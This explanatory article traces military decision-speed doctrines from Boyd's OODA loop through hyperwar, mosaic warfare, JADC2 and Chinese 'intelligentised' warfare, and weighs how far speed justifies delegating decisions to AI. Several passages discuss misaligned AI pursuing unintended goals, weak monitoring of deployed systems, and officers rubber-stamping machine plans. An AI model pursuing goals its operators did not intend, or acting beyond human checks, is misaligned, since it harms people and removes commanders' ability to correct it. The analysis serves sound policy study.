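# Decision-speed doctrines and the pressure to delegate military decisions to AI

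## What is a decision-speed doctrine, and what does it mean to delegate a decision to AI?

A decision-speed doctrine is the military teaching that the side that decides and acts faster than its opponent gains an advantage, and that armed forces should organise, train and equip themselves accordingly. The best-known source is John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the 1970s described conflict as a contest between decision cycles. Later versions include "hyperwar", meaning fighting with almost no human decisions, and JADC2, a US programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons in one network. Military planners now look to AI for this speed. People disagree about whether the doctrines give planners a good reason to hand decisions to machines, and if so, which decisions.

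An engagement in the Red Sea shows how little time a crew can have to make a decision. On the night of 30 January 2024, a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the US destroyer Gravely before the Phalanx, an automated radar-guided gun, destroyed it, according to Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, told Lendon that the missile was traveling at about 600 miles per hour and was about four seconds from the ship. US ships had stopped dozens of earlier missiles with longer-range interceptors, which engage at eight miles or more. At 600 miles per hour, a missile covers eight miles in 48 seconds, which is all the time a crew has if it first assesses the contact at that distance. The official who confirmed the engagement in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical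 mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the ship had resorted to its gun. Lendon does not say whether a sailor gave the order to fire or the crew had already set the gun to fire automatically.

Boyd's model, the OODA loop, divides the crew's work into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The crew observes by taking in information, such as a radar track, its speed and the state of their own ship. They orient by working out what the information means, for instance that the track is a missile and not an airliner. They then decide on a response, which may be a reflex or a deliberate plan. Finally, they act by carrying out the response and watching the result, which supplies the next observation and starts the loop again. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches the loop in much the same terms in *MCDP 6* (1996), a manual it still lists as current.

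Tempo is the rate at which one side completes such cycles relative to its opponent. A force can therefore raise its tempo by speeding up its own decisions or by disrupting the enemy's. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. It covers only attacks, whereas the OODA loop is meant to describe any decision in a conflict. Both take place within a system of command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, communications and equipment a commander uses to plan, direct and control a force.

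Military writers also separate three levels of war. The tactical level is the single fight, such as the Gravely's. The operational level is the campaign, in which commanders arrange many fights across a region. The strategic level concerns the state's aims, including whether to go to war, escalate or stop. The time available to decide ranges from seconds at the tactical level to weeks or months at the strategic level. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the OODA loop, a model devised for one pilot fighting another, scales up to the higher levels, because a large force contains many people running their own loops at different paces. If he is right, a good argument for letting a gun fire by itself at an incoming missile does not justify letting software choose the next move in a campaign.

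### The scale of delegation

Commanders were delegating decisions to save time long before they could delegate them to computers. *Command and Control Theory*, the second chapter of a U.S. Marine Corps manual, recommends letting junior leaders decide on the spot, guided by their knowledge of the overall mission, because a system that sends information to the top and waits for orders to come back down responds poorly to rapid change. The chapter gives machines a modest role. It expects them to process data faster than people do, but treats judgment as a purely human skill, beyond any AI of the time.

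Delegation to a machine means letting it perform a step of a decision, and it comes in degrees.

| What the machine does | What the human does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts information | Interprets it, chooses a response and gives the order | Human in the loop |
| Recommends one option | Approves or rejects it | Human in the loop |
| Acts unless vetoed | Watches and can stop the action | Human on the loop |
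| Acts alone | Sets the system going beforehand and has no part at the point of action | Human out of the loop |

Most of what militaries call AI decision support belongs in the upper half of the table. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software fits the OODA loop. In the first two steps, it parses raw intelligence and builds a picture of the situation. For the third, it generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action. One example is MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Its models pick out vehicles and structures, and Palantir claims that it can alert users when conditions they have set in advance arise. A person still decides, but reasons from a picture that the software has assembled, so even using AI to sort information delegates part of orientation.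 Wood and colleagues also warn that the way a system frames the options can itself undermine judgment.

The US Department of Defense has its own categories for weapons. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if, once activated, it engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even though it steers itself, because a person picked the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to the department's 2012 definition as the Federation of American Scientists reported it. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised ones, which roughly match acting unless vetoed, because an operator watches and can stop them. People routinely conflate these categories,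 which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The official categories classify a weapon by who selects the target, regardless of how the selection is made. If an operator picks a target from a list that software has ranked and then fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous under the definition above, whether the operator studied the list for an hour or tapped the top entry. A designer who cuts the number of options on the screen from five to one moves the system along the scale of delegation without changing the weapon's category.

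### Formal and effective delegation

Delegation can be formal or effective. Formal delegation is what the rules allow a machine to do. Effective delegation is what the machine decides in practice because the human in charge lacks the time, information or expertise to check it.

The time available can determine whether an officer makes a decision or only approves the machine's. Take the missile eight miles out, 48 seconds from the ship, and suppose that the software needs 5 seconds to produce a recommendation and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target. The officer then has at most 23 seconds to decide. If comparing the recommendation with the other sensors takes 30 seconds, the officer can approve or refuse it but cannot check it, so the machine effectively makes the decision even though a human formally gives the order. (Only the 48 seconds comes from the Red Sea case; the other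 figures are illustrative.) With ten minutes, the same officer under the same rule could make a real decision, although people also tend to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. People can also keep more control than the rules require. For example, a crew with permission to leave a gun on automatic may keep it under manual control in crowded waters.

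The main formal US rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Department of Defense, its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not simply require a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. The phrase may still become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee put it into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Allies word their policies differently, and The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, counts three formulations among Australia's coalition partners. Two forces could therefore fight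 side by side with the same software but under different formal limits.

Effective delegation is harder to observe from outside, but a recent US audit gives some indication of how closely AI systems will be monitored. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken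 at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are non-binding guidance. Still, a human check on a machine depends on someone noticing when the machine goes wrong, which is less likely if monitoring lapses after deployment.

### The argument from speed to delegation

The case for handing over decisions because of speed has a simple structure:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. The human is the slowest step in the decision.
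3. The rival will remove its humans from the decision, or may do so.
4. So we must hand more decisions to machines.

The following sections test these claims in turn. Official documents contain most of the pieces, though seldom side by side.

The first premise is established doctrine. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches in its 1996 manual that the side that consistently cycles through the loop faster gains more with each cycle, while the slower side's actions fit the real situation less and less. Even a small lead can be decisive if exploited repeatedly. The manual also says that a force that can move fast should still be willing to wait when the situation calls for patience, a qualification that later enthusiasts often omit.

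Thirty years later the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, made the same point in its AI strategy: "speed wins". By speed it partly meant the speed of adoption. The strategy describes military AI as a race and directs officials to measure how quickly they adopt and deploy new systems, as well as how quickly those systems complete an operational cycle. A military can be quick to buy software and slow to decide with it, or the reverse, so evidence that fast adopters do well would not show that fast deciders win battles.

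The second premise seems obvious in the Gravely's case, where four seconds remained, but much less so when a decision has to wait for a ship's passage, an ally's consent or a satellite's next orbit, because the human decision-maker may not be causing the delay.

Donald Trump stated a version of the third premise in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he wrote that America's competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He named no country and cited no evidence. He also drew a milder conclusion than the fourth line above: agencies should adopt AI faster, the Pentagon should update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and commanders should remain accountable. The words "or may do so" in the premise matter because intelligence could confirm or refute a forecast that the rival will automate, but evidence that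 the rival has kept humans in charge of decisions so far will not necessarily reassure a planner who is hedging against the possibility that it might.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on two further conditions. The machine must perform the step well enough that the time saved is worth the errors added, and there must be no better way to gain time, such as a longer-range sensor or a junior officer with authority to fire. The phrase "more decisions" also does not specify how far along the scale delegation should go. The Department of War's aims are broad. One of its flagship projects is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

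"Rival" in the third premise mainly means another state, but the same reasoning can apply to armed services, commands and companies competing within one state. The Department of War ranks its components' AI projects by speed and impact, and intends to base future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission effect. It is also planning a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, and the office preparing it can already influence what the services spend on autonomy, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). Suppliers face similar pressure, because a company that insists on tighter limits may lose work to one that accepts looser ones. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's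 National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, many observers read this clause as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI developer Anthropic.

None of the numbered premises concerns the AI's goals. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its operators did not intend. It can be fast and capable and still do great harm, because it is pursuing the wrong goals. In its January strategy, the Department of War told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It did not define alignment there or estimate either risk, so it gave commanders no evidence for judging when that comparison holds.

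## What did Boyd claim about speed?

John Boyd explained his theory in briefings that could last for hours, not in a book, and he kept rewriting the slides. Readers therefore still disagree about how much of the theory concerns speed. The main collection, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), came out two decades after his death and reproduces his slides from August 1987, one of 19 versions that the editor, Grant Hammond, had seen. The slides also leave out what Boyd said aloud. Ian Brown and Frans Osinga, who both study Boyd, have published a transcript of briefings he gave over three evenings at the Marine Corps University in 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, the website of Boyd's collaborator Chet Richards.

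### From dogfights to tempo

Boyd started with fighter aircraft. With the mathematician Tom Christie he developed energy-maneuverability theory, which compares fighters by how quickly they gain or lose energy, meaning height and speed taken together. The central quantity is specific excess power:

specific excess power = (thrust − drag) × speed ÷ weight

Take a fighter that weighs 15,000 pounds and flies at 600 feet per second, with 5,000 pounds of thrust and 2,000 pounds of drag. It gains energy at a rate equal to climbing 120 feet every second. If the pilot turns so hard that drag rises to 8,000 pounds, the fighter loses energy at the same rate. (The figures are illustrative.)

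Until about the late 1960s, aircraft designers had concentrated on gaining energy, according to Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010). Boyd argued that a pilot also needs to lose it, and above all to switch quickly between the two. He called these switches "fast transients" in his briefing *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (1976). A pilot under attack who slows and turns abruptly can make the pursuer overshoot, unless the pursuer can do the same and stay inside the turn.

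Boyd's best-known illustration came from the Korean War, where American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, published by From Balloons to Drones, describes a briefing in which he put the kill ratio at 11 to 1, or somewhere between 10 and 14 to 1, in the Sabre's favour. He credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which helped the pilot observe, and its hydraulic flight controls, which helped him act on a decision. The journalist James Fallows gave the same explanation in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1979 for why the Sabres kept beating MiGs that were supposedly "better" planes. If the Sabre pilot changes maneuver a little sooner each time, the MiG pilot is soon reacting to a position that the Sabre has already left.

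The story is plausible, but the kill ratio does not prove it. Historians have since revised the ratio downwards, and even an accurate figure would reflect the pilots' training and tactics as well as their planes' canopies and controls. Hammond notes that the American ratio against MiGs fell to nearly 1 to 1 in Vietnam. The early accounts in Boyd's briefing and Fallows's article described a cycle of observation, decision and action. They omitted orientation, which Boyd later called the most important step.

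### Getting inside the loop

Slightly East of New points out that Boyd was already extending the idea from dogfights to winning in general in the 1976 briefing. He gave a fuller version in *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing on military history that he expanded over the following decade. There he wrote that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's loop.

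Getting inside the loop means changing the situation before the opponent's response to the last change can take effect. The opponent then acts on a picture that no longer matches events. Boyd expected the mismatch to cause confusion, and wanted it to grow until the opponent both overreacted and underreacted and could no longer function as a whole. Speed can produce this effect, and so can deception, because an opponent who cannot tell which threat is real takes longer to respond or responds to the wrong one.

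Boyd advised commanders to compress their own time and stretch out the adversary's. Suppose two headquarters each need 30 minutes to respond to a change. One could gain a threefold advantage by cutting its own time to 10 minutes, or by jamming and misleading the other until it took 90. Only the first method requires that headquarters to decide faster.

*Patterns of Conflict* applies the idea to armies as well as aircraft. Boyd argued that the Mongols, though outnumbered, got inside their enemies' loops through better mobility, communications, intelligence and leadership. He said they also used terror and propaganda to make their forces seem to be everywhere. He found similar methods in the German infiltration tactics of 1918, in which small teams slipped through gaps in the enemy line, and in the armoured offensives of 1940.

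Boyd also addressed the problem that Daniels raises about applying a pilot's loop to a large force. He accepted that every level from platoon to theatre has its own cycle, and that the cycle lengthens as commanders have more events to consider. His solution was to let junior commanders work at their own fast pace within a slower plan, held together by a shared mission and a clear main effort. The 1918 offensives showed the danger of losing coordination between levels. The German assault units broke through, but Boyd concluded that the offensives failed at the level of corps and armies, partly because supplies and communications could not keep up and the leading troops were exhausted, problems that faster decisions by the assault teams would not have solved.

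### Boyd's case against a hardware solution

In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd turned from how to beat the enemy to how to run one's own side. He began with American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and Desert I, the failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran. The usual response, he complained, was to treat hardware as the solution, buying more sensors, computers, displays and satellites and tying them all into one giant command system. The system he criticised resembles the plans for all-domain command that came decades later.

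Boyd preferred to rely on unspoken understanding. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share experience of many different situations until they formed similar mental pictures. They could then act together with few explicit orders, which would save time and give an enemy less to intercept. Speed was still one of his aims in this briefing, but he expected it to come from trust and common experience.

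Boyd also warned that speed could harm the side that had it. Variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative, he wrote, lead to confusion and ultimately to chaos. A command system that makes people attend to its internal workings leaves them less able to notice changes outside, and Boyd thought such a system would eventually collapse. A headquarters could therefore issue orders faster but take longer to notice that they no longer made sense.

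### The final diagram

Boyd's own diagram of the OODA loop connects its four stages in several directions. It dates from June 1995 and belongs to a four-slide briefing that compressed his life's work, published as *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2010). Many textbooks draw the loop as four arrows in a circle, but Hammond says that Boyd never drew it that way.

| Arrow | Route | What it means |
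|---|---|---|
| Outside inputs | The world to observation | Events and information arrive whether or not anyone is ready |
| Feed forward | Observation to orientation, then decision, then action | The familiar four-step sequence |
| Implicit guidance and control | Orientation to observation | What people already believe affects what they look for and notice |
| Implicit guidance and control | Orientation to action | People act without making an explicit decision |
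| Feedback | Decision to observation, and action to observation | People take note of what they have decided and done |
| Interaction with the environment | Action to observation | The action changes the world, which people then observe |

Boyd's concept of orientation has five elements, which all affect one another. Genetic heritage covers what people are born with, such as reflexes and the limits of eyesight. Cultural traditions include the habits of a nation or a military service. Previous experiences supply patterns that people can recognise. New information may or may not fit those patterns. Analysis and synthesis means taking ideas apart and recombining the pieces. Boyd explained this with a thought experiment in which someone takes the skis from a ski slope, the outboard motor from a boat, the handlebars from a bicycle and the rubber treads from a toy tank, and combines them into a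 snowmobile.

A ship's watch officer can illustrate the arrows. When she sees a fast radar track, her training leads her to check its height first, which is implicit guidance from orientation to observation. If the track looks exactly like the missiles she has practised against, she may order the crew to fire almost without thinking, which is implicit guidance from orientation to action. If it looks odd, she has to decide explicitly. Boyd labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", so her order is a guess about what will work, and the result should change how she interprets the next track.

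The officer can therefore save time either by going through the explicit sequence more quickly or by understanding the situation well enough to skip the decision. The second approach works only if her orientation is right.

### The dispute over how to read him

One interpretation of Boyd, which may be called the speed reading, is that the side that completes its decision cycles fastest wins. Another, the orientation reading, is that the advantage goes to the side that keeps its own picture of events accurate while spoiling its opponent's. *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), by the Dutch air force officer and scholar Osinga, defends the orientation reading and presents Boyd as a theorist of adaptation whose ideas go well beyond fast decisions. Richards, who worked with Boyd on several of his briefings, also stresses orientation and the implicit links that lead from it.

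Boyd explicitly recommended a faster tempo, so the speed reading is not just a misunderstanding by later enthusiasts. He advised aircraft designers to seek quick sensors, high-speed weapons and rapid changes of maneuver. In *Organic Design* he quoted Napoleon's remark that lost space can be recovered but lost time cannot, and the German general Günther Blumentritt's principle that every minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage. Boyd made the point perhaps most bluntly in a later briefing, *The Strategic Game of ? and ?*, where he wrote that a side with a faster tempo can "fold" its adversary back inside himself until he can neither understand events nor keep up with them.

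Other slides are hard to reconcile with the view that Boyd was concerned only with speed. In *Organic Design* he called orientation the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. When he summed up *Patterns of Conflict*, he told commanders to be "more subtle, more indistinct, more irregular, and quicker" while appearing otherwise. Quickness comes last of the four, and the other three concern what the enemy can understand.

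Richards holds that a side with slower cycles can still have the initiative. In a hypothetical case, Blue's headquarters makes a new decision every hour and Red's makes one every three hours. Red has placed decoys in the north, and Blue believes the main attack will come there. In three hours Blue makes three decisions, each of which sends more of its reserves north. Red then makes its one decision and attacks in the south. If Blue needs four hours to bring its reserves back, Red has the initiative for at least that long, despite deciding a third as often. A slower headquarters than Blue's might have moved fewer troops north before it discovered the mistake.

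Boyd described a defence much like Red's plan. In his slides on countering a blitzkrieg, the defender thins out some sectors and uses delaying actions and baited retreats to draw the attacker in. It holds armoured forces in reserve and strikes when the attacker is strung out. The defender has to move fast then, but until that point its advantage comes from letting the attacker hurry in the wrong direction.

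The orientation reading fits Boyd's whole body of work better, especially the final diagram. Speed still matters on this reading. If two sides understand events equally well, the one that acts sooner should usually benefit, and part of a good orientation is being able to revise it quickly when the facts change. But on this reading, whether a shorter cycle is an advantage depends on how well the side using it understands events.

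The orientation reading also has a weakness that the speed reading lacks. An observer can time how quickly a headquarters makes decisions, but it is hard to measure which side is better oriented before the fighting is over. If an analyst assumes that the winner must have been better oriented, no battle could refute the theory. To avoid this, the analyst would have to record in advance what each side believed about the other, and then check those beliefs against what was true.

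### Two critics of the model

Jim Storr, a former British Army officer, rejects the loop altogether. In *The Human Face of War* (2009), he argues that armies observe, orient and act all the time but make decisions only now and then, which would mean there is no cycle for an enemy to get inside.

This objection only partly applies to the 1995 diagram, in which all the stages can go on at once and people can act without deciding. Storr's point still counts against the simple circle and against some of Boyd's language, since Boyd wrote of a "time cycle" at each level of command. But the idea of getting inside requires only a delay between a change in the situation and an effective response to it, not a cycle. Every army has such delays, though they differ from one task to another, and no single figure for "loop speed" could capture them.

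Stephen Robinson, an Australian military historian, argues in *The Blind Strategist* (2021) that Boyd took too much of his history from German generals and the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, whose post-war accounts flattered the generals' skill and Liddell Hart's own theories. Boyd's list of sources gives this charge some support, since it includes memoirs by Heinz Guderian, Erich von Manstein and Friedrich von Mellenthin, along with Liddell Hart's interviews with captured generals. Boyd also singled out Manstein as one of the few who could combine the lessons of earlier strategists.

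Boyd supported his model largely with historical examples that he chose himself, many of them victories that he explained afterwards. He drew on the Mongols, Napoleon and guerrilla wars as well as the German cases. If the German cases are unreliable, the model has less evidence behind it but remains a reasonable hypothesis. Studies that measure the effects of faster command are a better guide to whether it is true.

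### A case for automation or for intuition?

Implicit guidance is the part of Boyd's model that bears most directly on machines. Boyd clearly meant it as a case for training people until they can respond well by intuition, since he offered implicit understanding among people as an alternative to hardware. A planner could instead read it as a case for automation, reasoning that if the best fighters act without an explicit decision, software that recognises a pattern and responds at once is doing the same thing faster. Boyd's intention does not settle whether a machine could perform orientation.

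White (2026), in an essay for the US Army War College, argues that the American military is already replacing the loop, often without noticing. He describes the change in three stages. Software first merges observation and orientation by giving people a finished picture, as the F-35 fighter does when it combines sensor data on the pilot's visor. It then forecasts what the enemy will do. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", the system acts automatically once its confidence in a prediction passes a threshold that a person chose beforehand, and no person makes a decision at the time. White says some systems already work this way, including the Phalanx gun that saved the Gravely.

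White writes that the military is trading "the reflection and adaptability of the circle for the velocity of the arrow". He worries most that such a system predicts without understanding why. An enemy could feed it false signals to provoke the response the enemy wants, or do something absent from the historical data. White does not propose stopping the change, but he wants commanders to demand near-certainty before a system acts in an ambiguous crisis and to accept less certainty in a fast defensive fight. He adds that automated responses to uncertainty should favour restraint and that staffs should sometimes have to reconstruct a machine's reasoning by hand.

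Some commenters objected that White had started from the simplified loop. One argued that a fused sensor picture is a better-edited form of observation and may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up. The same commenter also pointed out that a confidence score reflects choices people made about training data and labels months or years before the system reached the battlefield.

Boyd's diagram supports this criticism and makes White's warning more precise. It includes an arrow straight from orientation to action, so a system can skip the decision step and still fit Boyd's model. The greater loss comes if the results of one action no longer change the orientation behind the next. An officer who fires at a decoy can become suspicious of the next track within seconds, but a system with a fixed model and threshold will treat the next decoy as it treated the first until someone changes its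 settings.

A crew that sets its gun to fire automatically has oriented in advance. When a missile is four seconds away, the crew may not have time to orient any other way. This works as long as the objects that meet the gun's criteria are the ones the crew meant to hit.

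## How did tempo become an argument for machine decisions?

Boyd expected commanders to save time by sharing experience with their subordinates, and he distrusted giant command systems. Later military thinkers kept his emphasis on tempo but sought it through technology, first with faster communications and then with software that could interpret information, propose plans or act by itself.

### Faster orders and faster networks

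The US Army adopted AirLand Battle in 1982 as its doctrine for fighting a larger Soviet army in Europe. One of its four tenets was agility, meaning the ability to act faster than the enemy. Commanders sought this speed through training and by explaining the purpose of an operation to junior leaders, who could then act without waiting for detailed orders. People still made the decisions, and technology helped mainly with finding and hitting distant targets. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, give the example of Assault Breaker, a Pentagon programme that combined stealth and precision weapons with third-party targeting, in which one unit finds a target for another to strike.

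American planners developed network-centric warfare from the mid-1990s. It used digital links to give every unit a shared picture of the battlefield, so that whoever saw a target could more quickly inform whoever could hit it. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, traces the concept to earlier ideas about manoeuvre and describes its aim as faster decision cycles. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, who helped to originate the concept, said that anyone uninterested in speed is "someone who's never been shot at", according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

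Cebrowski and his co-author John Garstka expected well-informed units to coordinate among themselves with little direction from above. Clark and colleagues think the concept instead centralised decisions, because it assumed a theatre commander who could see a wide area and communicate with every unit in it. A network allows either arrangement, since an admiral who can see each ship's radar picture can leave the captains alone or give them orders every hour. People decide in both cases, and an enemy who jams the links can deprive them of information and orders.

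Networks also created a new delay. Sensors could send data to headquarters almost instantly, but someone then had to interpret it. Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, said in an interview in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) that the United States could deploy a huge number of sensors, but that people still had to do much of the routine work of processing the data.

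### Hyperwar

Husain and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, predicted that machines would take over much more than this routine work. In their 2017 article *On Hyperwar*, they defined hyperwar as a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that responses become nearly instantaneous (the definition is reproduced in American Security Project's *Hyperwar*). They explain in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, that in the Second World War "hyperwar" implied a global conflict with many theatres at once. They kept the idea of many simultaneous actions but made automated speed the distinguishing feature.

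The 2017 article illustrates the idea with vignettes. In C4ISRNET's summary, swarms of uncrewed weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace find weak points in their targets and attack without human decisions. Husain said in the interview that a war between major powers might begin with cyberattacks that machines launch and control. He also asked whether an American carrier group would remain so hard to challenge once an enemy had AI-guided cruise missiles, combat drones and swarms of small, fast hydrofoils.

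The book extract gives several reasons for expecting machines to decide. One is that people can make only so many decisions before they tire, whereas an army can copy software as often as it likes. Husain and Allen support the point with research that they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, on judges who decided cases badly when their glucose was low. Other researchers have disputed the best-known study of this kind, which examined Israeli parole hearings, partly because the judges did not hear cases in random order. That study is weak evidence for replacing officers with machines, though few people would deny that tired officers make mistakes.

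Another reason is coordination. A small force can beat a larger one if it concentrates at one point before the enemy can reinforce, and Husain and Allen expect software to assemble and disperse such a force much faster than a staff could. If a staff took ten seconds to direct each of 300 drones, one round of orders would take 50 minutes, while software could direct them all at about the same moment. The advantage is smaller if an officer can give the whole swarm a single order and let the drones work out the details, which is closer to how Husain and Allen imagine command working.

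Husain and Allen also point out that a remotely piloted drone responds late because its signals take time to travel, and that an enemy can jam the link. Both are reasons to put control on board the drone, even if its software makes decisions no faster than the pilot.

In hyperwar, humans provide "broad, high-level inputs", and machines then make thousands of individual decisions with no further instruction. This places people out of the loop for most of the fighting. Husain told C4ISRNET, however, that the choice to start a war rests with humans, and that pulling the trigger might require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts. He also warned that a force that gives up human control too soon risks safety and transparency, while one that keeps too much will suffer against an enemy with tighter OODA loops.

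Other officers took up the idea with some unease. *Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' main statement of doctrine, says that military decisions require experience and creativity, not just mathematical computation. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, quotes that passage but adds that the search for fast and accurate options may still remove humans from many parts of the process.

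Husain had a commercial interest in the forecast. When C4ISRNET asked which technologies the government should fund, his list included natural language understanding and AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. SparkCognition sold products in both fields, and its press published the book. The forecast may still be right, but it needs support from people who had nothing to sell, especially his claim that hyperwar "is here".

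### Mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare gives a more detailed account of how a commander and a machine might share decisions. The concept comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which also sponsored the study by Clark and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Patt, one of those colleagues, had been a senior DARPA official and was running a robotics and AI company when the study appeared. The study treats mosaic warfare as one version of "decision-centric" warfare, in which a force tries to win by deciding faster and better than its enemy rather than by destroying as much of the enemy as possible.

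Clark and colleagues follow Boyd in concentrating on orientation. They assume that neither side can prevent the other from observing it with satellites, aircraft and commercial sensors. They therefore argue that a US force should try to confuse the enemy about what it is seeing while speeding up its own decisions. They would measure success by how many separate dilemmas the force creates for the enemy, and how quickly.

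Clark and colleagues would create more dilemmas for the enemy by breaking large units into smaller ones that commanders can combine in different ways. A frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace a group of three destroyers. A commander with three ships can form seven groups, counting single ships, but one with 12 smaller units can form 4,095. They acknowledge that commanders and their staffs would struggle to manage such a force without automated help. The need for AI therefore comes partly from the design of the force itself, and would exist even if the enemy decided slowly.

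They call their solution "human command and machine control", and it works as follows:

1. The commander sets the tasks and enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
2. The control system identifies the forces that it can reach by radio or data link.
3. The commander chooses which of these forces to make available.
4. The system asks each unit what it can contribute, and the units reply with "bids" based on factors such as their position and capabilities. The study compares this to a ride-sharing app.
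5. The system simulates different combinations and proposes one or more plans.
6. The commander accepts a plan, or changes the tasks and runs the system again.

Human staff would send out the orders at first, and the system might do so later. A commander would control only the forces they could communicate with, so if jamming divided a large force, each part would continue under its own officer, perhaps a very junior one. That officer would have no planning staff, and the software would do much of the work a staff normally does.

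Under this scheme a human remains in the loop, at least formally. Clark and colleagues distinguish it from a system that would set its own tasks and approve its own plans. But the scheme gives officers reasons to leave more to the machine. Clark and colleagues concede that running the system repeatedly could use up some of the gain in tempo, so an officer in a hurry has a reason to take the first plan. They also expect commanders to scrutinise its recommendations at first and to accept them more readily once the system has a good record.

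In the think tank's wargames, participants tended to accept the system's plans "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this to the game's very simplified units and its control system, which lacked the simulation tools a real one would have. Players also risk nothing by accepting a bad plan, so the result does not predict how officers would behave in war. But it does show that requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone checks the plan.

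The case for mosaic warfare also depends partly on AI being available. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, suggests that decision-centric warfare may be the most effective way for a military to exploit AI and autonomous systems. Here planners start with a technology and look for a doctrine that makes good use of it. This is a reasonable way to innovate, and the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft, but a doctrine designed to use a technology is not independent evidence that commanders need it.

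### All-domain command

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy summary for its network programme, JADC2 (Joint All-Domain Command and Control), divides command into three functions, "sense, make sense, and act". Sensing means collecting and sharing information. Making sense means analysing that information to understand what is happening and predict what will happen next, and the strategy proposes using AI to help with this. Acting includes making the decision and sending it to the forces that will carry it out.

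These functions cover the same ground as Boyd's loop, but "decide" is no longer a separate step. The strategy still provides for human decision-making, aided by technical means of understanding and predicting the adversary. It aims to speed up the flow of information and its interpretation, but leaves those who build and use particular systems to determine how to divide the work of deciding between humans and machines.

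The related term "decision advantage" is still common. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, applies it to systems that rank targets, combine sensor data and shorten decision time. Watson argues that advantage is moving from individual ships and missiles to the process that connects them. If so, an enemy also gains more by corrupting that process, because one false picture could misdirect many weapons.

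### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military writers describe a similar development. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, used Chinese-language articles, official plans and technical publications to examine what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected from AI. PLA strategists predicted a move from "informatised" warfare, which depends on information technology, to "intelligentised" warfare, which would depend on AI to the same degree. Wang Kebin, a Chinese major general, divided the change into three stages: digital equipment, then networks, then intelligence. By 2017 the earlier stages had left the PLA with more data than it could use effectively, a problem Husain would have recognised.

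The PLA hoped to speed up command itself. Kania found that it was particularly interested in using AI to help commanders make operational and even strategic decisions. Much of this interest followed the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the Go champion Lee Sedol. PLA strategists held seminars about the match, and one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is flawed because Go players can see every stone and cannot change the rules, while a commander has to act on partial and perhaps false information against an enemy who can do something entirely new. Some Chinese authors also warned that AI was not "all powerful".

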